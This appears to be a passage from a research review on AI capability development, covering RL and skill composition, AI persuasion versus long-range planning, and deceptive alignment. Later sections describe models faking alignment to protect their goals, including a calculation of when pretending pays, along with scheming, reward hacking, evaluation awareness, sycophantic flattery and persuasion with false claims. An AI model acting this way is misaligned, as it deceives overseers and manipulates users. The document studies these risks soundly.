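Training on examples that combine skills also helped in other experiments. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on problems that chain four string functions. Fine-tuning on combinations first brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, using half as many training tokens.

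*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from the two-part problems it had seen in fine-tuning to problems with three to five parts. When fine-tuning included no combined problems, the model gained nothing from reinforcement learning, even though it could do the individual parts. The paper notes the tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model did learn to combine parts. Gemma's rare successes suggest one way both results could be right. Two models that know the same parts may differ in whether they ever produce a full solution by chance.

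Rewarding skills separately is much less effective at teaching models to combine them than rewarding their combined use. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training on them separately, but almost always failed problems that required both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined problems also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills didn't reliably improve performance on combined problems. Models may therefore acquire composite abilities much sooner if developers reward whole projects rather than isolated exercises in the same skills.

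### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning much earlier than developers usually do. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and ran reinforcement learning from checkpoints along the way. Reinforcement learning from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. If the skill counts as emerging when pass@1 reaches 10%, reinforcement learning made it emerge earlier in pretraining.

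At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds didn't improve at all, and the reported scores come only from runs that improved. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model trained this way saw no worked solutions after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, using a model four times as large and training on an extra 10 billion tokens of math-rich text. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one, while the extra text increased the gain substantially.

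Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the pass@k dispute. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning, then fell slightly during reinforcement learning while pass@1 rose. They suggest that the earlier fine-tuning causes this drop in pass@32, because a model already trained on solutions to the same questions has less left to discover.

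That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models of Yue and colleagues had no separate fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning and still narrowed. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining included undisclosed synthetic mathematics data, which could have had a similar effect to fine-tuning. The number of attempts may also matter, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while many of the base models in the earlier study overtook their reinforcement-trained versions only at higher numbers. Extending the newer tests to 1,024 attempts would show whether the gain lasts.

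### Larger models and realistic tasks

The experiments that best separate old skills from new ones use small models and artificial tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used models with 100 million parameters, and Qu used models with fewer than 2 billion. In both cases, the researchers knew exactly which component skills a problem required. This is harder to know for a software project or a mathematical proof, because there are usually several ways to do it and people may disagree about its components.

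The larger models that Yue and colleagues tested are more realistic, but their training was modest compared with what leading laboratories now do. The researchers suggest that much longer training, or tasks in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce new abilities. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), one model's pass@8 on Terminal-Bench, a test of such multi-turn work at a computer's command line, fell from 46.1% to 39.3% over 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A version with extra training on similar work beforehand stayed at 45% to 46%. The fall amounts to six tasks out of 89 in a single run, so it could easily be chance.

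A leading developer could settle much of the question for its own models by choosing problems whose answers can't be guessed, such as programming tasks with thorough tests, and sampling the base model many times on each before reinforcement learning. To be 95% confident that the success rate on a problem is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 failures in a row. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 300 million tokens per problem, which is expensive but feasible for a few dozen problems. The developer should also give the base model a good prompt with worked examples, so that it doesn't fail just because it misunderstands the format.

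The developer would then run reinforcement learning with several random seeds and give the trained models the same problems. If they solved half of the problems that the base model had failed 30,000 times, reinforcement learning would have added abilities in any practical sense. If the base model had already solved nearly every newly solved problem at least once, the result would support Yue and colleagues. The developer would also need to record the base model's success rate on the practice problems, because Gemma's gains began with successes that the test problems had not revealed.

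## Does persuasion arrive before long-range strategy?

If reward determines the order in which models acquire capabilities, persuasion should come well before long-range strategy, because its results can be measured sooner. A persuasive conversation takes minutes, and afterwards someone can ask the other person what they think. A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail.

### Barnes's argument

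In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, an AI alignment researcher who later founded METR, argued in detail that society might face highly persuasive AI before it faced AI that could make its own long-term plans. She thought a gap of several years was plausible.

Her main reason was that persuasion is a shorter task. Developers could train a model on conversations lasting minutes to hours. She argued that this would be much easier than training it to act in the world over days to years, even if the reward depended on what the person believed several days later. A model could also start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and the attitude a person expresses during the conversation gives an early sign of whether the persuasion is working. Barnes guessed that persuading most people depends less on careful argument than on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy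 or shared identity, all of which suit machine learning.

She also calculated what feedback would cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 5 million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute chats at about $3.33 each. Feedback on strategy is much scarcer. If judging a six-month plan took one person about 1,000 hours of full-time work, the same money would cover 5,000 attempts, and the developer could run only two rounds a year.

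Barnes defined three grades of persuasion. Each requires the result to occur with a probability of about one half for a given person.

| Grade | What has to happen | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | The person knows that the AI may lie and fake its evidence. After talking to it for as long as they like, they trust it above other sources for at least a few days. | 15% |
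| Companion bot | After some months with a persona tailored to them, the person is emotionally attached to it. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
| Assistant bot | The person turns to it for advice, expects it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they can't check, and lets it filter much of their information. | 30% |

Each probability is the chance that the grade becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress, at least a year before "long-horizon strategic planning". Elsewhere in the essay she described AI that can make general plans across domains over months, and gave the example of automating 90% of a chief executive's job. She called her numbers "very made-up". All three are below 50%, so although she argued that persuasion could come first, she thought each of these demanding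 versions would probably not arrive that early.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

Barnes herself raised many of the objections to her argument. People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should still work. Research into mind control, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She replied that personal attention has always been scarce. Friends and partners probably change people's views much more than canvassers do, and an AI could give everyone as much attention as a friend or partner does.

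The feedback is also worse than the number of chats suggests. People may not believe what they say just after a conversation, and any change in their opinion may not last. A developer who waits three months to reward the opinions people still hold can run only four rounds of feedback a year.

Changes in opinion also vary widely between people, which makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose one way of opening a chat shifts opinions by one point more than another on a 100-point scale, and the shift varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer would need about 6,300 chats with each opening to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a total cost of about $42,000. By comparison, a program can check an answer in mathematics for a fraction of a cent.

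On the reward view, models should therefore learn checkable fields such as mathematics before persuasion. That wouldn't contradict Barnes, who compared persuasion with planning. It would count against her view if models learned to plan as a by-product of checkable work. A software project can take weeks, yet a program can test the result in a minute. By practising on longer and longer projects, a model might become a capable planner before anyone had paid for 30 million chats.

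### What makes a model persuasive

The largest body of evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

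The design separates several possible causes.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | +2.3 |
| The same, developers' own finished models | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
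| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 |

To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same conversational training. In this group, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Scale had no reliable effect among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same scale, but they differed by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

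The persuasion reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method didn't change the Llama model's parameters, so the model could already produce the better replies. Part of the ability was present before selection, as with the base models that solve more problems when they get more attempts.

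At Barnes's price, those 56,283 conversations would have cost less than $190,000, about 0.2% of her budget. So a small amount of the feedback she described was enough to clearly improve open models. The gain was much smaller for models that developers had already post-trained, perhaps because those models' candidate replies were more alike.

The results are evidence against her guess about tactics. The most effective of eight prompts was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. Prompts based on moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on sympathetic listening) were less effective than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

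Many of the extra claims were false. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims didn't seem to be more persuasive because they were false, since telling a large Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims.

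### Against debaters and canvassers

Barnes took the most charismatic people as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading models with several groups of skilled people, including debaters and canvassers, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

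Participants chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which. The shifts below are in points on the opinion scale, relative to those of people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
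| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their one-point gain in persuasion was within the margin of error. None of the 275 people in the debating and online-worker groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who began by opposing the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

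Speed and length seem to explain most of the lead. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The restriction changed length and delay together, so this result can't separate their effects. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, which suggests that length mattered more, but 13 groups is a small sample.

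A model that persuades by making 37 claims in a quarter of an hour doesn't need a strategy that extends beyond the conversation. The models' skill wasn't only a matter of typing fast, since they matched well-prepared experts even at human speed, but the task didn't require longer planning at that speed either.

A further experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

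The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month. The evidence therefore supports Barnes's doubts about lasting persuasion more than her doubts about immediate persuasion.

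The comparison also covered only text conversations between strangers. Canvassers may do better in person, and people may listen more to someone they already trust. Participants were paid to hold a long conversation about policy, which few people seek out.

### Training models to persuade

The models in these contests were general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. Other researchers have trained models specifically to persuade, using Bayesian persuasion, a theory of when a speaker should reveal information. The theory, developed by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, assumes that a sender chooses what evidence to produce and that a receiver knows this and updates their beliefs rationally.

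Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor orders a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A positive result raises the probability of guilt to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), or exactly 50%. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though only 30% are guilty and the prosecutor never lies.

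Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned this theory into a training task. They used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for moving another language model towards a claim. Training increased the average shift over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, shifted the same listener model by 1.27 points without this training.

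The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before training, the small model moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, over six times as far as it moved the Llama listener. Training raised the Mistral shift to 1.67, so the skill carried over to a listener the model hadn't practised on. But since the two listeners responded so differently, people may also respond very differently from either.

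In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) gave a persuader of the same size a module that predicts how far the listener agrees with possible objections. The persuader outperformed GPT-4o by a relative 39.4%, again with models as listeners. Small models can evidently be trained for this kind of persuasion, but the result doesn't mean that a 3-billion-parameter model would outperform GPT-4o at persuading people.

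Real listeners don't all update rationally. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, simulated different kinds of listener in games based on old London criminal trials. One of their formulas can be written as

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. A rational judge has α = β = 1. A judge who gives evidence too little weight has a β below 1. With β = 0.5, the prosecutor's positive test raises the probability of guilt only to about 40%, and the judge acquits. The prosecutor would need a more accurate test, and could then win at most 43% of cases.

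Small models trained against varied listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against rational listeners, and the advantage held against GPT-5-mini. This supports the idea that persuaders improve by practising on a range of people, or on good simulations of them. Simulated listeners also cost far less than Barnes's $3.33 per chat.

Games of this kind provide little evidence about strategy over months. The prosecutor has a fixed goal, a known set of moves and a few rounds in which to make them. Shen and colleagues' chess models learned to find better moves through reinforcement learning, but chess puzzles also restart instantly and have definite answers. Cheng, Shen and colleagues cite work in which training on games improved models' reasoning, but that doesn't show whether it also improves planning in the real world, where goals conflict and results come late.

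### Approval as a reward

OpenAI has already trained a widely used model on easily collected human feedback, with a different result. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

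Part of the cause was a new reward signal, added in the update and based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. It had earlier blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but good ratings in trials with users persuaded the company to launch it.

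Persuasion differs from flattery because a persuader chooses the direction in which to move someone. If a voter rates a proposed tax at 20 out of 100, a model instructed to argue for the tax succeeds by raising the rating to, say, 35. A model optimizing for the voter's approval would do better to agree that the tax is a bad idea, which would leave the rating at 20 or lower it. That model would score zero or less in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues.

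Approval could still help a model gain influence over time. People may return to an assistant that agrees with them and come to rely on it for questions they can't check, which is a requirement in Barnes's definition of an assistant bot. She warned in 2021 that training on naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. The GPT-4o episode bears out that warning and shows how easily a model learns from short conversations with plentiful feedback, but it isn't evidence that the model could change a user's mind on request.

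### Planning over months

The closest thing to a running measure of long-range planning is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates it. METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t)).

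The 50% horizon is the value of t at which a = b log₂ t. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is almost nine times as long as o3's. The two estimates use different task sets, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the newer set, most results stayed within the old margins of error.

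A plan that occupies one person for three months takes about 500 working hours. Going from 16 hours to 500 requires five more doublings. At four months per doubling, a pace that METR thought possible from 2024 onwards, models would reach 500 hours around the start of 2028. At seven months, they would reach it in the spring of 2029. Both dates are for a 50% success rate, and both assume that the trend continues far beyond the tasks METR can currently measure.

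They also refer to software. METR's tracker uses over a hundred software tasks, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) warns that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, while AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. A program that takes a person two days to write has a clear goal and can usually be tested quickly. Running a company for three months means choosing between goals, dealing with rivals and staff, and waiting for events that no one controls. A 500-hour horizon on software would therefore be only partial evidence of the planning that Barnes described.

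The trend gives some support to the idea that models can learn to plan by training on tasks whose results can be checked. The length of software tasks that models can complete has grown quickly, and software is one of the fields where developers can most easily reward success. It is much less clear whether the skill carries over to a chief executive's work.

### Social understanding and action planning in the same models

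Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Language models had rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of various abilities. The researchers estimated each system's level on eight broad abilities from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

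| Ability | Average estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts and meanings | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Integrating information and control | 3.7 | 59% |
| Memory for events | 3.2 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 | 57% |
| Keeping track of objects | 0.3 | 46% |

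Social cognition was among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest, the order Barnes's argument suggests. The gap is hard to interpret because Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each ability and don't assume that level 4 in one is as demanding as level 4 in another. Accuracy was only eight percentage points higher on social questions than on planning questions, though it is a rougher measure because most questions need several abilities at once.

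The strongest model had also closed much of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on action planning, while the best of the other five systems scored 2.37 and the five averaged about 1.5. Four of the six systems were small or older models, so the six-system average describes the leading models of 2026 poorly. Planning still matters a great deal for the kind of work Barnes had in mind, since the 410 employees in the study ranked it among the most important abilities for almost every work activity.

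Both sets of questions test abilities slightly different from the ones in her argument. The social questions are mostly about what a character in a story believes or feels. A good persuader should be able to answer them, but answering them isn't persuasion. The planning questions include short puzzles about the right sequence of actions, such as how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A model could do well on both sets and still be unable to win anyone's trust or run a project for a month.

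### Barnes's forecast by her own definitions

By a loose standard, persuasion has come first. In experiments that began in October 2025, general-purpose models outdid elite debaters in text, while METR still measured models' time horizons in hours. Models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months earlier, so mathematics, where answers can be checked, was at least not behind persuasion. These dates partly reflect when researchers ran the tests. Earlier AI systems had also faced professional debaters, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that they couldn't match the debaters' rhetoric.

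The evidence supports her conclusion better than her explanation. The models that beat the debaters relied on pretraining, general post-training and a prompt telling them to supply information, not on practice in millions of paid chats. Persuasion looks more like a by-product of knowing many facts and writing fluently than a skill developers built through reward. Reward-based selection did make models more persuasive, but mainly those that started out weaker.

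None of the experiments tests Barnes's three definitions. Her definition of highly competent persuasion requires people to trust the AI above other sources even though they know it may be lying. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, and they measured opinions on single issues, not trust. The share of opponents who changed sides, 48%, is close to Barnes's figure of one-half only by coincidence. Her definition also allows fake video and unlimited time, which could make an AI more persuasive than it was with text, but knowing that it may be lying could make people more resistant.

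The companion bot depends on months of contact. The effect of one conversation fades, but Barnes pointed out that an AI only has to bring people back before it wears off. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remained by the next one, the effect would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before. Real effects on opinion may not add up this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research.

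The assistant bot is probably the closest to reality. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, some of them for political questions. But wide use doesn't show that half of people would trust an assistant over their friends and let it filter their news.

The forecast also requires persuasion to arrive at least a year before long-range planning. A level of persuasion that was already possible in October 2026 counts only if long-range planning stays out of reach until October 2027. On the faster software trend, 500-hour projects would become possible only a few months after that. If the assistant bot first becomes possible in late 2027, the gap could be less than a year. The broader planning that Barnes described may well take longer, which would help her forecast.

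Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of whether 15% and 30% were good estimates. Her 30% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the assistant bot arrives in time and 0.09 if it doesn't. Her condition is also about what $100 million could achieve, so the forecast could come true without anyone spending the money, and OpenAI, for one, no longer tracks persuasion in its risk framework.

Researchers could test the assistant definition by giving 400 randomly chosen volunteers a capable assistant for six months, then asking whom they would believe on questions they couldn't check. This would estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share who would believe the assistant over other sources. A similar test of planning would need many companies or projects, each run for months, because one success could be luck. Persuasion is therefore easier to detect as well as easier to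 practise, and would probably seem to arrive first even if models acquired both abilities at the same time.

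## Does a model understand its training before its goals are settled?

A persuasive model that can also plan over long periods might have a reason to mislead its developers. It could behave well only while they can still change it. Whether training leads to this may depend on the order in which a model develops three things: an understanding of what its developers want, an understanding that it is in training (usually called situational awareness), and goals that extend beyond the current task. A goal here means an objective that a model uses to choose between actions. How far language models have goals in this sense is an open question.

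### If the goal comes first

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective developers train a network on from the objective the trained network pursues, if it pursues one at all. In one example, developers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its results in training can't show which.

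Their more worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which an agent understands the developers' objective but serves it only to protect its own goal from change. In their example, the developers want the agent to go to corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many of five runs as possible. The developers correct it only during the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of those runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

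The better choice depends on how much the agent values the future. If each run is worth a fraction γ of the one before, waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, compared with 1 for going to B immediately. Waiting is better only if γ is above about 0.68. With 1,000 training runs followed by 3,000 others, γ would have to be above about 0.995. An agent in a long training process therefore has reason to pretend only if its goal covers runs very far in the future.

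Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent must have a goal that extends across updates to its parameters. It must understand that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

The order matters because information about the developers' objective can either change the agent's goal or just add to its knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each visible mistake closes 1% of the gap between the agent's goal and the intended one, and that the agent stops making such mistakes once it understands what the developers want. About 82% of the gap remains if that takes 20 mistakes, but less than 1% if it takes 500. In an analysis they called speculative, Hubinger and colleagues thought that the agent might understand the objective before its goal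 matched it, partly because gradient descent changes the agent only slightly after any one mistake. The agent's goal would then hardly affect its behaviour in training, so there would be little pressure on the goal to change.

### If the understanding comes first

David Wheaton replies that the dangerous order is unlikely. He puts the chance of deceptive alignment in AI powerful enough to transform society below 1% by default. He assumes developers will keep pretraining models on text and then use human feedback on varied tasks to train them to follow directions within ethical limits.

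He argues that pretraining produces neither long-term goals nor situational awareness. The next token always comes from the text, whatever the model predicted, so a model can't gain by making a worse prediction now to get an easier one later. Knowing that it is in training also doesn't help a model predict most internet text. The two properties lead to deception only in combination. Gradient descent calculates the effect of each small change separately, so it won't strengthen one property for the sake of the other.

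Pretraining does, however, teach a model what directions and ethical norms are. When fine-tuning begins, the model already has a concept of the intended goal, and the easiest change is to make that concept its goal. The concept doesn't have to be accurate. A model whose goal is its flawed idea of ethics can't pretend to be ethical, because it has no separate concept of ethics to imitate. Training that corrects the idea also corrects the goal. A model whose goal is to make paperclips has separate concepts of its goal and the intended one, so it could begin pretending even with a poor grasp of ethics.

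Wheaton expects long-term goals to come even later, because developers will start with short tasks, and training a model to pursue a goal that spans years might take years. In the meantime, training would include many examples where the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour, and these would correct the model's goal. In the invented example, he expects closer to 500 mistakes than to 20.

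### Carlsmith on the premises

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the arguments and puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. By "scheming" he means performing well in training in order to gain power later. His estimate is for a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level, that is already aware of its situation and has trained on long real-world tasks. Wheaton doesn't take awareness or long-term goals for granted, so the two estimates are only partly comparable. If only one in ten powerful models met Carlsmith's conditions, and no others schemed, the probability across all powerful models would be 2.5%.

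Some of Carlsmith's rough calculations support Wheaton's claim that a model can easily adopt a goal it already understands. He supposes that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each takes up at most a millionth. A scheming model would need those concepts too, so a simpler goal would free very little capacity. If a model can do 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and uses ten of them to decide to cooperate with training, it loses 0.1% of the steps it could have used on the task. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, but he thinks the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

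He is less sure that training would select the intended goal. Few goals lead directly to good performance, but many long-term goals could lead to it as a means to an end. He gives this "counting argument" substantial weight but doesn't treat it as a proof, because training may favour one kind of goal even if another kind is more numerous. Similarly, someone who prefers Mexican food may go to the only Mexican restaurant in a town that has ten Chinese ones.

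Carlsmith expects situational awareness by default, at least in models that do real tasks with live internet access, because awareness helps with those tasks and the necessary information is easy to find. Wheaton's case against early awareness is about pretraining, so both could be right about different stages.

The premise about long-term goals is the hardest to assess. Carlsmith describes two ways a goal could extend beyond an episode, the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about results. Training could produce such a goal because the goal motivates good performance, or the goal could arise for unrelated reasons. Wheaton's point about small, separate changes is an objection to the first possibility. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously, though he compares it to the mistaken intuition that eyes couldn't have evolved. The objection doesn't rule out a goal that arises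 by accident, perhaps because goals have no time limit unless training supplies one. Training would still penalise such a goal whenever it reduced reward on the current task, but a model that understood its situation could avoid the penalty by performing well.

Carlsmith also questions Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that a model could protect its goal by performing well in training. He imagines stacking bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He might end up with quite different values, perhaps an obsession with bricks. If training affects models similarly, pretending would do little to preserve a model's goal, and a model that understood this would have less reason to pretend.

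Wheaton also leaves out the difference between what developers want and what they reward. If human raters reward a pleasing falsehood, a model that understands both honesty and the raters' habits will get more reward by telling the falsehood. Wheaton treats models that pursue reward directly as a separate danger, so models could still learn to deceive even if he is right about deceptive alignment.

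### What each objective teaches

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that text-trained models can describe neural networks and their uses at length. Such facts help a model predict articles about AI, so next-token training should teach them fairly early. But a model can know how companies train chatbots without applying that knowledge to itself, which requires what *Taken out of context* (2023) calls self-locating knowledge. A model with self-locating knowledge could use what it knows about how similar models are scored to get a high score itself. The paper judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best. It left open whether pretraining alone could produce more, since the objective rewards predicting human documents and not making accurate statements about oneself.

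After pretraining, a model has more use for knowledge about itself. For example, an assistant that knows it can't look up today's weather can say so instead of inventing a forecast, and human raters would probably prefer that.

Long-term goals seem most likely to come from rewards for long tasks. Carlsmith thinks training on long episodes makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. His example is a model trained to make a lot of money for a company over the next year. Such a model would already have to plan far ahead, and its goal might not stop at the end of the year. Developers generally do this kind of training after pretraining, and often after simpler fine-tuning, so long-term goals probably form late.

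A model therefore probably learns facts about AI and the intended goal first, then gains self-locating knowledge, and then forms long-term goals. This order is reassuring on Wheaton's argument, because the model understands the intended goal before it has any long-term goal to protect. But Carlsmith hopes that developers can find and correct bad goals before a model becomes aware of its situation. If awareness comes before long-term goals, developers lose that opportunity, and a bad goal could motivate pretence as soon as it forms. Wheaton and Carlsmith could agree on the order and still disagree about whether the model's long-term goal will be the one its developers intended.

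### Steinhardt's forecasts

In early 2023, Jacob Steinhardt gave a probability above 50% that both deception and optimization would emerge and lead future models to exploit flaws in their rewards. He defines deception as misleading a supervisor instead of doing the task, because misleading earns at least as much reward, whatever the model's intent. He defines optimization as choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences.

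Steinhardt expected deception to increase as developers collected more feedback, because models would learn more about what human raters believe and overlook. Longer conversations would also reveal more about each rater.

Steinhardt's forecast about optimization complicates Wheaton's account of pretraining. People plan what they write, and novels and histories describe people carrying out plans, so a model that can represent plans will predict text better. Pretraining could therefore teach a model to plan without giving it a long-term goal, and reinforcement learning could then train the model to use this ability. He also points out that a prompt can make a model act like a character with long-term goals. If so, a model's goals may vary with the prompt, and there may be no single moment in training when they settle.

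His definition of deception doesn't require situational awareness or a goal beyond the current task, so his forecast could come true even if deceptive alignment never occurred.

### What researchers have measured

*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, supports part of Steinhardt's forecast. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on five games, each with a different flaw in its rewards or rules. The models consistently learned to exploit the flaws, sacrificing correctness or safety. The strategies carried over to new tasks, and other models could learn them from data generated by a capable model. But the result doesn't show which of the three things came first, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward by trial and error, without knowing that it is in training or caring about anything beyond the game.

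Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is easier to track. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported on part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model recognised such a test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

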